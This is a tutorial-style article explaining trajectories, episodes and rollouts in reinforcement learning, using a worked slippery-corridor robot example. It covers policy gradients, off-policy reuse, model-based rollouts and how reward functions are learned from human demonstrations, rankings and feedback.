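# Trajectories, Episodes and Rollouts in Reinforcement Learning, and How Rewards Are Learned from Them

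## What are a trajectory, an episode and a rollout?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or *agent*, takes a series of actions in an *environment*, such as a board game, a physics simulation or a computer with a web browser. Each step receives a numerical score, the *reward*, and training adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. A *trajectory* is the ordered record of the situations the agent passed through and the actions it took during a run. An *episode* is one run from a start to an end. A *rollout* is the act of running the agent to get a trajectory, though many people use the word for the trajectory itself.

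The reward is easy to write down for a board game, but not for much of what people want from a machine. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg, where a simple hand-written reward often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. They instead showed people pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, asked which was better, and fitted a reward function to the answers. Because people judge pieces of trajectories in this method, it matters exactly what each piece contains and leaves out.

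### States, actions and a corridor

At every step the environment is in some *state*, $s$, which is a complete description of the situation. The agent may have access to the full state or only to an *observation*, $o$, which can omit parts of it. *Part 1* of OpenAI's reinforcement learning tutorial notes that authors often write $s$ where $o$ would be correct, since the agent can only act on what it observes. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a maze where the agent sees only what is in front of it, so one image of a door may fit many places that each call for a different action. The agent then has to use its past observations to build a summary of where it is. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, calls this summary the *agent state* and points out that it need not match the true state.

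The *policy*, $\pi$, is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. It gives a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$. In modern systems, it is usually a neural network whose parameters change during training.

The standard mathematical framework is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. OpenAI's version has five parts: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R(s, a, s')$, a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a distribution $\rho_0$ over starting states. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) lists seven, adding the terminal states, at which a run ends, and a discount factor, which weights later rewards. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This is better read as a requirement on the state than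 as a claim about the world, since the state must include everything from the past that affects the future. If necessary, the state can include the entire history, and then, as Murphy notes, the assumption loses no generality.

A robot is in a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. It starts in cell 2, and the run ends when it reaches the goal, cell 4. Each step gives a reward of −1, so the robot does best by reaching the goal quickly. In every cell, its policy is to go right with probability 0.8 and left with probability 0.2. The floor is slippery, so a move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. A move left from cell 0 hits a wall and also leaves it in place. From cell 2, the robot ends up one cell to the right with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, one cell to the left with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and in the same cell with probability 0.10. Training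 can change the 0.8, which is part of the policy, but not the 0.9, which is part of the environment.

### What the record contains

In OpenAI's definition a trajectory holds states and actions and nothing else:

$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$$

The robot's quickest run is (2, right, 3, right, 4). Murphy puts the rewards in as well, so that the same run becomes (2, right, −1, 3, right, −1, 4), and so does *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023). (A small trap for anyone who moves between texts: some number the reward for action $a_t$ as $r_t$, others as $r_{t+1}$.)

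Whether a trajectory includes rewards often makes no difference. If the reward is a known, fixed function of state, action and next state, anyone can compute the rewards from the states and actions. The difference matters when the reward function is unknown. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) studies how to recover a reward function from people's choices between stretches of behaviour. It starts from an MDP with the reward function removed, and the stretches people compare contain no reward information, because the reward function is what the method has to find.

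Christiano and colleagues depart further from the textbook by using observations instead of states, so their record is $(o_0, a_0), (o_1, a_1), \dots$ This matches what a system that learns from pixels receives, but two states that look alike become the same entry. A single frame of a video game, for example, doesn't show which way the ball is travelling. In their Atari experiments, they made the reward a function of the preceding four observations.

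Papers also differ slightly in where the record ends. For Christiano and colleagues, a stretch of length $k$ has $k$ observations and $k$ actions, so it ends with an action. For Knox and colleagues, a stretch of the same length has $k$ actions and $k + 1$ states, so it ends with the state that the last action led to. In the corridor example, the record (2, right, 3, right) doesn't show whether the robot reached the goal, because one move in ten fails. The record (2, right, 3, right, 4) shows that it did.

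Leaving out the actions also loses information. Suppose the robot occupies cells 2, 2, 3, 4 in turn. It may have stayed in cell 2 at first because a move right failed, which has probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, or because a move left failed, which has probability 0.02. These are different trajectories, since the robot chose the sensible action in the first and the wrong one in the second. A person watching a video would see the cells but not the commands, so they could only guess the first action, and guessing "right" would be correct four times in five.

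### Episodes, rollouts and segments

An episode starts in a state drawn from the starting distribution $\rho_0$ and runs until it ends, after which the environment resets for the next episode. Its length is usually random. Murphy's example is a conversation with a chatbot, whose length depends on the user's replies and the chatbot's own choices. If the number of steps is fixed and known in advance, the task is called a *finite horizon* problem. Some tasks have no episodes because the agent could go on forever. For these *continual* tasks, researchers replace the sum of rewards with the average reward.

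Definitions differ on what counts as the end of an episode. Zhao defines an episode as a full trajectory from the initial state to a terminal state, and treats a run that hits a maximum length as only a segment of an episode. Some people also count that run as an episode, using the term whether the task ended (*termination*) or a time limit cut the run off (*truncation*).

"Rollout" has two senses in NVIDIA's *Key Terminology*, a glossary for the company's software for training language models. The verb means executing a policy in an environment and recording what happens, and the noun means the resulting sequence of states, actions and rewards. According to the glossary, people use "rollout" and "trajectory" interchangeably because one rollout produces exactly one trajectory. The same vocabulary has thus carried over to agents that write text and call software tools.

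Other sources use the words almost interchangeably. OpenAI says that trajectories are often called episodes or rollouts. *Ecole* (2021), on a software library for combinatorial optimisation, treats "episode" and "trajectory" as synonyms. *Secure Control Systems for Autonomous Quadrotors against Cyber-Attacks* (2024) calls the states, actions and rewards of one episode a "policy rollout". Some definitions conflict. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* uses "trajectory" only for full episodes and calls the part up to time $t$ a "history", whereas *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* calls that part a "trajectory". *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) allows trajectories in general to be infinite and uses "episode" for one cycle from the start state to a reset.

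Using "trajectory", "episode" and "rollout" interchangeably usually does no harm. If every rollout goes from a start state to an end, all three words refer to the same record. They no longer do when a rollout stops partway or when someone takes a segment from the middle.

A *segment* is a contiguous stretch of a trajectory. A segment shown as video is a *clip*, and Christiano and colleagues used clips one to two seconds long in their experiments. If the robot's episode passes through cells 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, then (1, right, 2, right, 3) is a segment of two transitions that includes neither the start of the episode nor the goal. An episode's first state is drawn from $\rho_0$, but a segment can start anywhere in a trajectory, so two segments being compared will generally start from different states. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this makes human comparisons harder to interpret. For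 example, a robot that starts its clip in cell 3 has an easier task than one that starts in cell 1, whatever either of them does next.

### How probable is a given trajectory?

Once the policy and the environment are fixed, every trajectory has a definite probability. For $T$ steps it is

$$P(\tau \mid \pi) = \rho_0(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The formula takes the probability of starting in $s_0$ and, for each step, multiplies it by the probability that the policy picks that action and the probability that the action leads to the next state. The product is this simple because of the Markov assumption, without which every factor would depend on the whole past. When the reward is also random, Murphy adds a factor at each step for the probability of that reward.

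The robot always starts in cell 2, so the first factor is 1. For the path 2, 3, 4 both actions must be "right" and both must succeed:

$$(0.8 \times 0.9) \times (0.8 \times 0.9) = 0.72^2 \approx 0.52$$

The path 2, 1, 2, 3, 4 needs one successful move left and three successful moves right:

$$(0.2 \times 0.9) \times 0.72^3 \approx 0.067$$

In a real problem nobody can do this calculation, because nobody knows the transition probabilities of a busy street or of a user in a chat. The policy's factors are known, because the agent's own network outputs them. We can still easily sample from the distribution by running the policy.

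### Return, value and advantage

The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. The path 2, 3, 4 takes two steps and has a return of −2, while the path 2, 1, 2, 3, 4 takes four steps and has a return of −4. The *partial return* is the sum of the rewards over a segment.

Many algorithms use a *discounted* return, in which a reward counts for less the later it comes. With a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the return from time $t$ onward is

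$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot's two paths score −1.9 and about −3.44 instead of −2 and −4. Murphy gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the sum finite when a run may never end, as long as the rewards are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, and it favours reaching the goal quickly. If the only reward is 1 on arrival and $\gamma = 0.99$, arriving in 15 steps is worth 0.86 and arriving in 17 steps 0.84.

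How much this matters depends on the rewards. Murphy works through a corridor like the robot's, with five cells in a row and a reward of 1 for entering the goal at one end, but no cost per step. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts, so only the last move into the goal has any value. With $\gamma = 1$, both directions are equally good from the middle cell, since the agent can turn round after a wrong step and still collect the same 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the shortest route is best. The robot's reward of −1 per step makes the shortest route best even without a discount.

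The discount factor is formally part of the task, but in practice it is treated partly as a setting to tune. Zhao reports that with neural networks a lower $\gamma$ generally gives more stable performance, even when the stated objective is undiscounted. OpenAI observes that practitioners often optimise the undiscounted return while using a discount in their estimates.

Those estimates are mostly of *value*. The value of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the average return from that state onward if the agent follows policy $\pi$. The value of an action, $Q^\pi(s, a)$, is the average return if the agent takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Values obey a consistency rule, the Bellman equation: the value of a state is the average immediate reward plus the average value (discounted, if there is a discount) of wherever the agent lands next. For the robot in cell 2, with no discount,

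$$V(2) = -1 + 0.72\,V(3) + 0.18\,V(1) + 0.10\,V(2)$$

Each of the cells 0 to 3 has one such equation, and the goal has value 0. Solving the four equations together gives values of −6.79, −5.40, −3.67 and −1.84 for cells 0, 1, 2 and 3. The robot needs 3.67 steps on average to reach the goal from its starting cell, although the shortest route takes two.

The *advantage* of an action measures how much better it is than what the policy does on average in that state:

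$$A^\pi(s, a) = Q^\pi(s, a) - V^\pi(s)$$

In cell 2, going right has a value of −1 + 0.9 × (−1.84) + 0.1 × (−3.67), or −3.03, and going left has a value of −6.23. The cell's own value is −3.67, so the advantage is +0.64 for right and −2.56 for left. Weighted by how often the policy picks each action, the two advantages cancel (0.8 × 0.64 = 0.2 × 2.56), as they do for any policy in any state. An advantage is therefore relative to a policy. If the robot always went right, going right would have an advantage of exactly zero, even though the move would be no worse, because the average would no longer include moves to the left.

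### Why one run says little about a policy

The robot's policy never changes during all this, yet its runs differ. Chance enters when the policy draws an action and again when the floor does or doesn't let the robot move; in many tasks the starting state varies too. No limit exists on how long the robot can dither, so the number of possible trajectories is infinite. Summing the probabilities of all the ways to arrive in a given number of steps gives this distribution:

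| Steps to the goal | Return | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 0.518 |
| 3 | −3 | 0.104 |
| 4 | −4 | 0.150 |
| 5 or more | −5 or lower | 0.228 |

The most common result, −2, is also the best possible one, and it flatters the policy. The average is −3.67, with a standard deviation of about 2.6. This is why the standard objective in reinforcement learning is an average over trajectories, the expected return:

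$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\,[R(\tau)]$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the return of trajectory $\tau$, and the subscript means that the trajectories come from running $\pi$.

A second, better robot always goes right. On the same slippery floor, it needs 2 / 0.9 steps on average, so its expected return is −2.22. If each robot runs once, the better one gets the higher return only about 46% of the time. They tie about 44% of the time, and the worse robot wins the remaining 10%. Even with perfect scoring, someone who saw one run of each would pick out the better policy less than half the time. With a hundred runs of each, the chance error in the worse robot's average return falls to about 0.26. The gap between the two policies' expected returns is 1.45, so the ranking is no longer in doubt.

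## How are rollouts collected, and how does an agent learn from them?

A hundred runs of each robot were enough to rank two fixed policies. Training needs far more, because it keeps changing the policy, and runs of the old policy are only partly informative about the new one.

### The collection loop

The program that collects rollouts is a short loop. It resets the environment and feeds the first observation to the policy, which outputs action probabilities. The program samples an action from these probabilities and passes it to the environment, which returns a reward, the next observation and a flag that marks whether the episode is over. The program records the step and repeats the process with the next observation. When the episode is over, it resets the environment and starts a new episode.

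Collecting rollouts from one environment is slow because the network must run once for every step. Most systems run many copies of the environment side by side so the network can process all their observations at once. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) describes how this works in *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a widely used training algorithm. With the settings for Atari games, 8 copies of a game run for 128 steps each, giving 1,024 steps. The learner splits these into four batches of 256 and goes over the whole set four times, making 16 updates to the network. It then discards the data, and the games resume from where they stopped.

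These rollouts have a fixed length, regardless of where episodes begin and end. The corridor robot needs 3.67 steps on average, so a 128-step rollout would hold about 35 of its episodes, the last one probably unfinished. An Atari game can last 100,000 steps before the default time limit stops it, which would take 782 rollouts. If a rollout stops in the middle of an episode, the learner uses an estimate of the next state's value in place of the missing rewards. ICLR Blog Track lists the more obvious design of playing one whole episode and then learning from it as a common mistake. That design uses one environment at a time, and a very long episode takes up a lot of memory before the agent has learned anything from it.

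Each recorded step contains more than the states and actions of the textbook trajectory. In Ray's *Key Concepts*, documentation for the RLlib software library, a typical batch has the observation, the action, the reward, the next observation, the end-of-episode flag and the step's position in its episode. It also has the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the chosen action, which the learner needs later to compare the policy that acted with the policy it is training.

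The record can also differ from what happened in the game. In the Atari set-up, each action repeats for four frames, so 1,024 steps cover about 4,096 frames of play. The software reduces every reward to +1, 0 or −1 and marks the loss of a life as the end of an episode even though the game continues.

With a fixed budget, running more environments means collecting shorter rollouts from each. According to a post on the ICLR Blog Track, Andrychowicz and colleagues reported in 2021 that many environments with short rollouts gave more data per second but worse performance. The post argues that wall-clock time matters more, citing the simulator Brax, where 2,048 environments and rollouts of only 20 steps trained a usable robot controller within a minute. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) argue that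 PPO often stops improving because the policy changes too much between rollouts, given how noisy each batch is. Adding environments reduces the noise, and in PPO it also keeps the policy closer to the one that collected the data. In a demanding physics game where standard settings stalled after less than ten billion steps, more than a million parallel environments kept the agent improving up to a trillion steps.

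### From the probability of a trajectory to a gradient

Suppose the policy is a network with parameters $\theta$. Training should move $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected return, and this direction is the gradient $\nabla_\theta J$. At first sight it looks impossible to compute, because the unknown transition probabilities are part of every $P(\tau \mid \theta)$ in the expected return:

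$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid \theta)\, R(\tau)$$

The derivation in OpenAI's *Part 3* gets round this in a few lines. The return of a given trajectory doesn't depend on $\theta$, so only the probability changes. By the chain rule, $\nabla \log P = \nabla P / P$, and therefore $\nabla P = P\, \nabla \log P$. Substituting this gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid \theta)\, \nabla_\theta \log P(\tau \mid \theta)\, R(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log P(\tau \mid \theta)\, R(\tau)\big]$$

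The gradient is now an average over trajectories, and, as Irpan (2017) points out, an average is something one can estimate by sampling. The logarithm also turns the product of probabilities into a sum:

$$\log P(\tau \mid \theta) = \log \rho_0(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \log P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\big]$$

The starting distribution and the transition probabilities don't contain $\theta$, so their gradients are zero. What remains is the *policy gradient*:

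$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R(\tau)\right]$$

Both factors in the brackets are available after a run, since the network can compute the first and the second is the sum of the recorded rewards. The agent can therefore learn without knowing the environment's dynamics, although they still affect the result by determining which trajectories appear in the sample. The reward does not have to be a smooth function or even a known formula, so the same method works when the reward comes from another network trained on people's judgements.

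In the corridor, one number $\theta$ sets the probability of going right in every cell, through $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$. At $p = 0.8$, the gradient of the log-probability is $1 - p = 0.2$ for a move right and $-p = -0.8$ for a move left. Neither expression includes the slippery floor's 0.9. Solving the corridor exactly gives an expected-return gradient of 1.84, so the robot should go right more often.

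The estimate from a single run can have the wrong sign, and only the average over many runs is reliable. The best possible run, 2, 3, 4, has two moves right and a return of −2, so its estimate is 0.4 × (−2) = −0.8. An update on that run alone would make going right less likely. The worse run 2, 1, 2, 3, 4 has one move left and three right, and gives (−0.8 + 0.6) × (−4) = +0.8, which has the correct sign. This happens because all returns in this task are negative, so the formula lowers the probability of every move the robot makes, and lowers it more after worse runs.

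### Getting more out of the same runs

Part of the noise comes from giving an action credit for things that happened before it. A reward the robot received in its first step can't tell us whether its third action was good. OpenAI's derivation shows that one can drop the earlier rewards without changing the average, and weight each action only by the *reward-to-go*, the sum of the rewards from that step onward:

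$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \sum_{t'=t}^{T-1} r_{t'}\right]$$

Past rewards add only noise to the gradient estimate, because they are already fixed when the robot chooses an action and they multiply a log-probability gradient that averages zero. Weighting each action's log-probability gradient by how often the policy picks that action gives the gradient of the action's probability. The probabilities in a state always add up to 1, so these gradients add up to 0. For the robot, the weighted sum is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0.

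The same fact allows a second improvement, which is to subtract a *baseline*, any quantity that depends only on the state, from each action's weight. The average stays the same. The usual baseline is the value of the state, which makes each weight a one-run estimate of the action's advantage. For the run 2, 3, 4, the first move has a reward-to-go of −2 against a value of −3.67, and the second has −1 against −1.84. Both differences are positive, so the best run now makes going right more likely.

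For the corridor one can work out exactly how much each step helps. The last column gives the number of runs that brings the standard error down to a tenth of the true gradient:

| Weight on each action | Average estimate | Standard deviation for one run | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return of the whole run | 1.84 | 9.0 | about 2,400 |
| Reward-to-go | 1.84 | 6.7 | about 1,300 |
| Reward-to-go minus value | 1.84 | 4.3 | about 550 |

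In a real task the values are unknown, so a second network learns to predict them from the same rollouts. Its errors make the baseline less effective, but they don't bias the gradient as long as the baseline depends only on the state.

Programs usually implement this as a "loss" to minimise, which is the format neural-network software uses. OpenAI warns readers that it is not a loss in the ordinary sense. Its gradient is correct at the current policy, on data collected with that policy. After the first update, the loss is no longer connected to performance, so it can keep falling while the agent gets worse.

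### Using old trajectories

The policy gradient is an average over trajectories from the *current* policy, so strictly speaking one update makes the whole batch out of date. Methods that collect new data after each update are *on-policy*. This is wasteful when every run takes time on a physical robot. There are two main ways to reuse data from an older policy.

The first is to correct for the difference. Let $\mu$ be the old policy and $\pi$ the new one. To estimate an average under $\pi$ from runs of $\mu$, one multiplies each run by its *importance weight*, the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies:

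$$w(\tau) = \frac{P(\tau \mid \pi)}{P(\tau \mid \mu)} = \frac{\rho_0(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}{\rho_0(s_0)\prod_t \mu(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)} = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The environment's terms cancel, so the weight is a product of one known ratio per step. This lets us evaluate the robot that always goes right using only runs of the first robot. Each move right contributes a ratio of 1/0.8 = 1.25, so the run 2, 3, 4 gets a weight of 1.25² ≈ 1.56, and any run with a move left gets a weight of 0. The weighted returns average −2.22, which is the correct answer. We can't evaluate the first robot using runs of the robot that always goes right, because those runs contain no data about what happens after a move left.

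A product of many ratios is unstable. If every ratio is 1.1, the weight after 50 steps is about 117, and if every ratio is 0.9, it is about 0.005. Two policies that are almost identical at each step can therefore assign very different probabilities to a whole trajectory.

Real runs mix ratios above and below 1, but the method still works poorly when runs are long. Suppose the corridor is much longer and the new policy goes right with probability 0.88 instead of 0.8. Each move right then multiplies the weight by 1.1, and each move left multiplies it by 0.6. A typical 50-step run under the old policy has 40 moves right and 10 left, so its weight is only 0.27. The weights still average exactly 1 because a few rare runs have very large weights. By a common rule of thumb, a thousand runs from the old policy are then about as useful as 140 from the new one. With 200 steps, they are less useful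 than a single new run.

PPO avoids the product by using each step's ratio separately and multiplying it by that step's advantage. It also *clips* the ratio, so a step stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio has passed a limit in the direction the advantage favours. In the Atari settings the limits are 0.9 and 1.1. The per-step ratio doesn't account for the new policy also reaching different states, so the approximation is good only while the two policies stay close. PPO can therefore go over its 1,024 steps four times, but it can't learn from data collected by a much older policy.

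The second way is a *replay buffer*, a large store of past transitions, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Methods that use one are *off-policy*. They learn the value of actions from the Bellman equation, which involves one transition at a time, instead of estimating the policy gradient from whole runs. An old transition is still a valid sample of what the environment does after that action, whichever policy chose it. The learner estimates the value of the next state using the action the current policy would take there, so it needs no product of ratios. In the extreme case, *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and never acts in the environment during training.

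Replay also has drawbacks. Value estimates can be badly wrong for actions that rarely appear in the buffer. A buffer that stores single transitions in no particular order also doesn't preserve trajectories, so anyone who wants people to judge segments must record the order too.

### Play-outs that choose a move

In backgammon, a "rollout" is a way to choose a move that requires no learning. The player tries each legal move in simulation, plays the game to the end many times with different dice, and picks the move with the best average result. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (Tesauro and Galperin, 1996) turned this into a general method that works with any policy and a simulator. The method estimates the value of each action by running the policy after that action, then takes the best one. If the corridor robot did this in cell 2, it would find averages near −3.03 for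 right and −6.23 for left, so it would go right every time. It would then act better than its own policy without changing the policy's parameters.

The method requires a great deal of computation. A typical position has about 20 legal moves, and their values often differ by around 0.01 points, in a game scored from −3 to +3. Telling them apart takes 10,000 or more play-outs per move. Even after dropping clearly bad moves early, Tesauro and Galperin needed about a million decisions by the underlying policy to choose one move. They ran the computation on 16 to 32 nodes of an IBM supercomputer.

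Rollouts greatly improved play. One simple network at about the level of a human beginner lost 0.65 points per game to TD-Gammon, a strong neural-network program playing without lookahead. With rollouts, the same network lost 0.02 points per game. A somewhat better network went from losing 0.32 points per game to winning 0.04.

TD-Gammon's own network was too slow to play games out to the end, so Tesauro and Galperin stopped each play-out after 7 steps and used the network's estimate of the position reached. These *truncated rollouts* are less noisy because they involve fewer dice rolls, but any bias in the network's estimate affects their results. On a set of 800 test positions, truncated rollouts cut TD-Gammon's average loss per move from 0.0120 to 0.0018 points. Tesauro and Galperin estimate that the best human players lose 0.005 to 0.006 points per move, though they caution that the test's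 correct answers came from TD-Gammon's own rollouts.

Backgammon players still use the word in this sense. The GNU Backgammon manual describes how to reduce the noise in a rollout by subtracting the estimated luck of each dice roll. A baseline in the policy gradient reduces noise in a similar way, by subtracting the return the agent could have expected anyway.

### Rollouts inside a learned model

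Backgammon has exact rules, so a simulated game is as good as a real one. For a physical robot, one can instead train a network to predict the next state and reward, and run the policy inside this *learned model*. This generates data without running the robot, but the model's errors compound because each prediction becomes the input to the next. A small mistake puts the rollout in a slightly wrong state, and later mistakes carry it into states for which the model has no training data.

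In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) derived a bound on the gap between the return in the model and the return in reality. It grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$. They also analysed *branched* rollouts, which start from real states in the replay buffer and run for only $k$ steps in the model. The bound for these is smallest at $k = 0$, which means not using the model, but it is based on a worst-case assumption about how much the model's error grows when the policy changes. When they measured this growth, they found that it was smaller for models trained on more data. With the measured error, the bound can be smallest at a $k$ above zero.

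Their algorithm, MBPO, fills a second buffer with these short rollouts and trains an off-policy learner on it. On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 steps in the environment as the same learner without a model did after 3 million. On a hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit, 200-step rollouts did worse, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from.

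Short model rollouts also make old data more useful. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) notes that the starting states come from older policies but the actions come from the current one, so the generated data are closer to on-policy than the data in the buffer they start from. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), practical versions often train on 5 to 20 times as much generated data as real data once the model is good enough.

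A fixed rollout length is crude, since a model may be reliable for a hundred steps from one state and for two from another. In *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) separate the randomness of the environment from the uncertainty caused by too little data. They stop a rollout when the uncertainty from too little data gets too large, either in a single step or added up over the rollout. On the hopping robot this allowed rollouts of up to 100 steps, against 11 for MBPO at the same stage, and the generated states stayed closer to the real ones. Better data didn't always improve learning, however, and training was unstable on a simulated humanoid. They think this was probably because the value networks overfitted.

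Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, challenge the preference for short rollouts more directly. They study offline learning, where value estimates tend to be too high for actions missing from the dataset and no new data arrive to correct them. Most methods penalise unfamiliar actions to counter this, but Ni and colleagues use long rollouts instead. The learning target for an $H$-step rollout is the sum of the predicted rewards plus $\gamma^H$ times the estimated value of the last state. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that unreliable estimate is weighted 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.08 after 256. Their agent routinely used rollouts of 64 to 512 steps, and versions with short rollouts failed because they severely overestimated values. Across 33 datasets, the agent was competitive with the leading methods and set new records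 on 7.

This doesn't overturn the earlier experiments. Janner and colleagues kept collecting real data, which regularly corrected their value estimates, and long rollouts therefore helped less. Ni and colleagues also branched their rollouts from real states, and they stopped a rollout when the predictions of several models trained on the same data began to diverge.

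## Why ask people to compare stretches of behaviour?

Every learning method described so far needs a reward for each step. The corridor problem specified a reward of −1, but in most real tasks someone has to supply the reward. Some people can write it as a formula, others can perform the task themselves, and many can only recognise good behaviour when they see it.

### Writing the reward or showing the task

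To write a reward by hand, a person must express the goal in quantities that the program can measure. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, describe the usual practice as trial and error, in which practitioners adjust the reward until the agent's behaviour looks acceptable. The result can still miss the real goal, even in tasks small enough to list every state. Sometimes nobody knows where to start, as with the swarm of robots that Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) describe in *APRIL*. An engineer may know what the swarm should do as a whole, but not what to reward each robot for.

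Instead of writing the formula, a person can demonstrate the task while the program records the states and actions. The simplest way to use the record is *behavioural cloning*, which trains a network to predict the person's action in each state. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a drone that learned to follow a forest trail from images taken by cameras mounted on a hiker, with the hiker's walking direction as the correct action. Small mistakes compound, as they do in rollouts in a learned model. One remedy is to have the demonstrator give the correct actions for the states the learner actually reaches, and then retrain the network.

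*Inverse reinforcement learning*, for which Ng and Russell published algorithms in 2000, looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated trajectories score best. Many versions describe each state by a list of features $\phi(s)$, such as the agent's speed or whether it has hit a pedestrian, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The return of a trajectory is then a weighted sum of its feature totals:

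$$R(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t\, w \cdot \phi(s_t) = w \cdot \mu(\tau), \qquad \mu(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)$$

The program finds the best policy for the current weights $w$, runs it, and compares its feature totals with those of the demonstrations. It then changes the weights so that the demonstrations outscore every policy found so far. It repeats these steps until the agent's behaviour is close enough to the demonstrator's.

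Suppose the only feature in the corridor is a 1 for every step taken, with weight $w$. A demonstrator who always goes right needs 2.22 steps on average, and the first robot needs 3.67. The demonstrator outscores the robot only if $2.22w > 3.67w$, so $w$ must be negative, but weights of −1 and −10 fit the demonstrations equally well. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues offered a way to choose between such weights by assuming that demonstrators are imperfect and that the probability of a trajectory grows with $e^{R(\tau)}$. On a floor that never slips, $w = -1$ makes the two-step path $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as a given four-step path, while $w = -10$ makes it about 485 million times as likely. The estimated weight then depends on how often the demonstrator takes a detour.

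Most of these algorithms need a lot of computation because they solve a complete reinforcement learning problem in every round. A more basic limit is that someone must be able to perform the task, and few people can steer a robot with dozens of joints and a body unlike their own. An agent that only matches its demonstrator also can't do better than the demonstrator. Brown, Goo and colleagues addressed this last limit in 2019 with T-REX, which learns from demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best. It fits a reward that gives the better-ranked trajectories a higher return, and an agent that maximises this reward can outperform the best demonstration. For example, if someone ranks corridor runs of eight, six and four steps from worst to best, a penalty for each step explains the ranking, and an agent that minimises the total penalty will take the shortest route, which is two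 steps.

### Scoring what the agent does

People who can't perform a task can often still judge how well it is done. In TAMER, a person watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval of its actions as they happen. A model learns to predict these signals, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) reports that agents trained with a deep-learning version of TAMER played better than the people who trained them.

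When people score each step, it can be hard to know what their signals mean. Trainers often praise an improvement and stop once the agent makes it consistently. In the corridor, such a trainer's praise for moving right would fade to zero as the robot learned to always go right. A program that treated the praise as a reward would then estimate that moving right was worthless. The move's advantage also fades to zero, so COACH, a later method, treats the signal as an advantage. But some trainers mostly praise and others mostly punish, and their silence can mean approval or disapproval depending on their instructions. In simulations that Zhang and colleagues cite, whether such algorithms converged depended critically on whether the feedback had the meaning they assumed.

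Scoring every step also takes too much time. Deep reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, and nobody can watch all of it. Single actions can also be hard to judge. A person can't tell whether a twitch in one joint of a simulated robot is good or bad without seeing what follows, but can judge a longer stretch by its outcome. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) points out that single steps are sometimes easier to compare. In a video game, for example, a person can compare two actions by looking at one frame instead of a whole video. This works only if the frame shows enough to decide.

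A person can judge many steps at once by scoring a whole trajectory, but they need to use the scale consistently. Kharyal and colleagues had eight people rate segments from two simulated robot tasks and let them choose how many categories to use. The raters chose between 4 and 12 categories, and often gave different ratings to segments with similar true returns. People's standards can also shift during training, because a run that looks good early on may look poor once the agent has improved.

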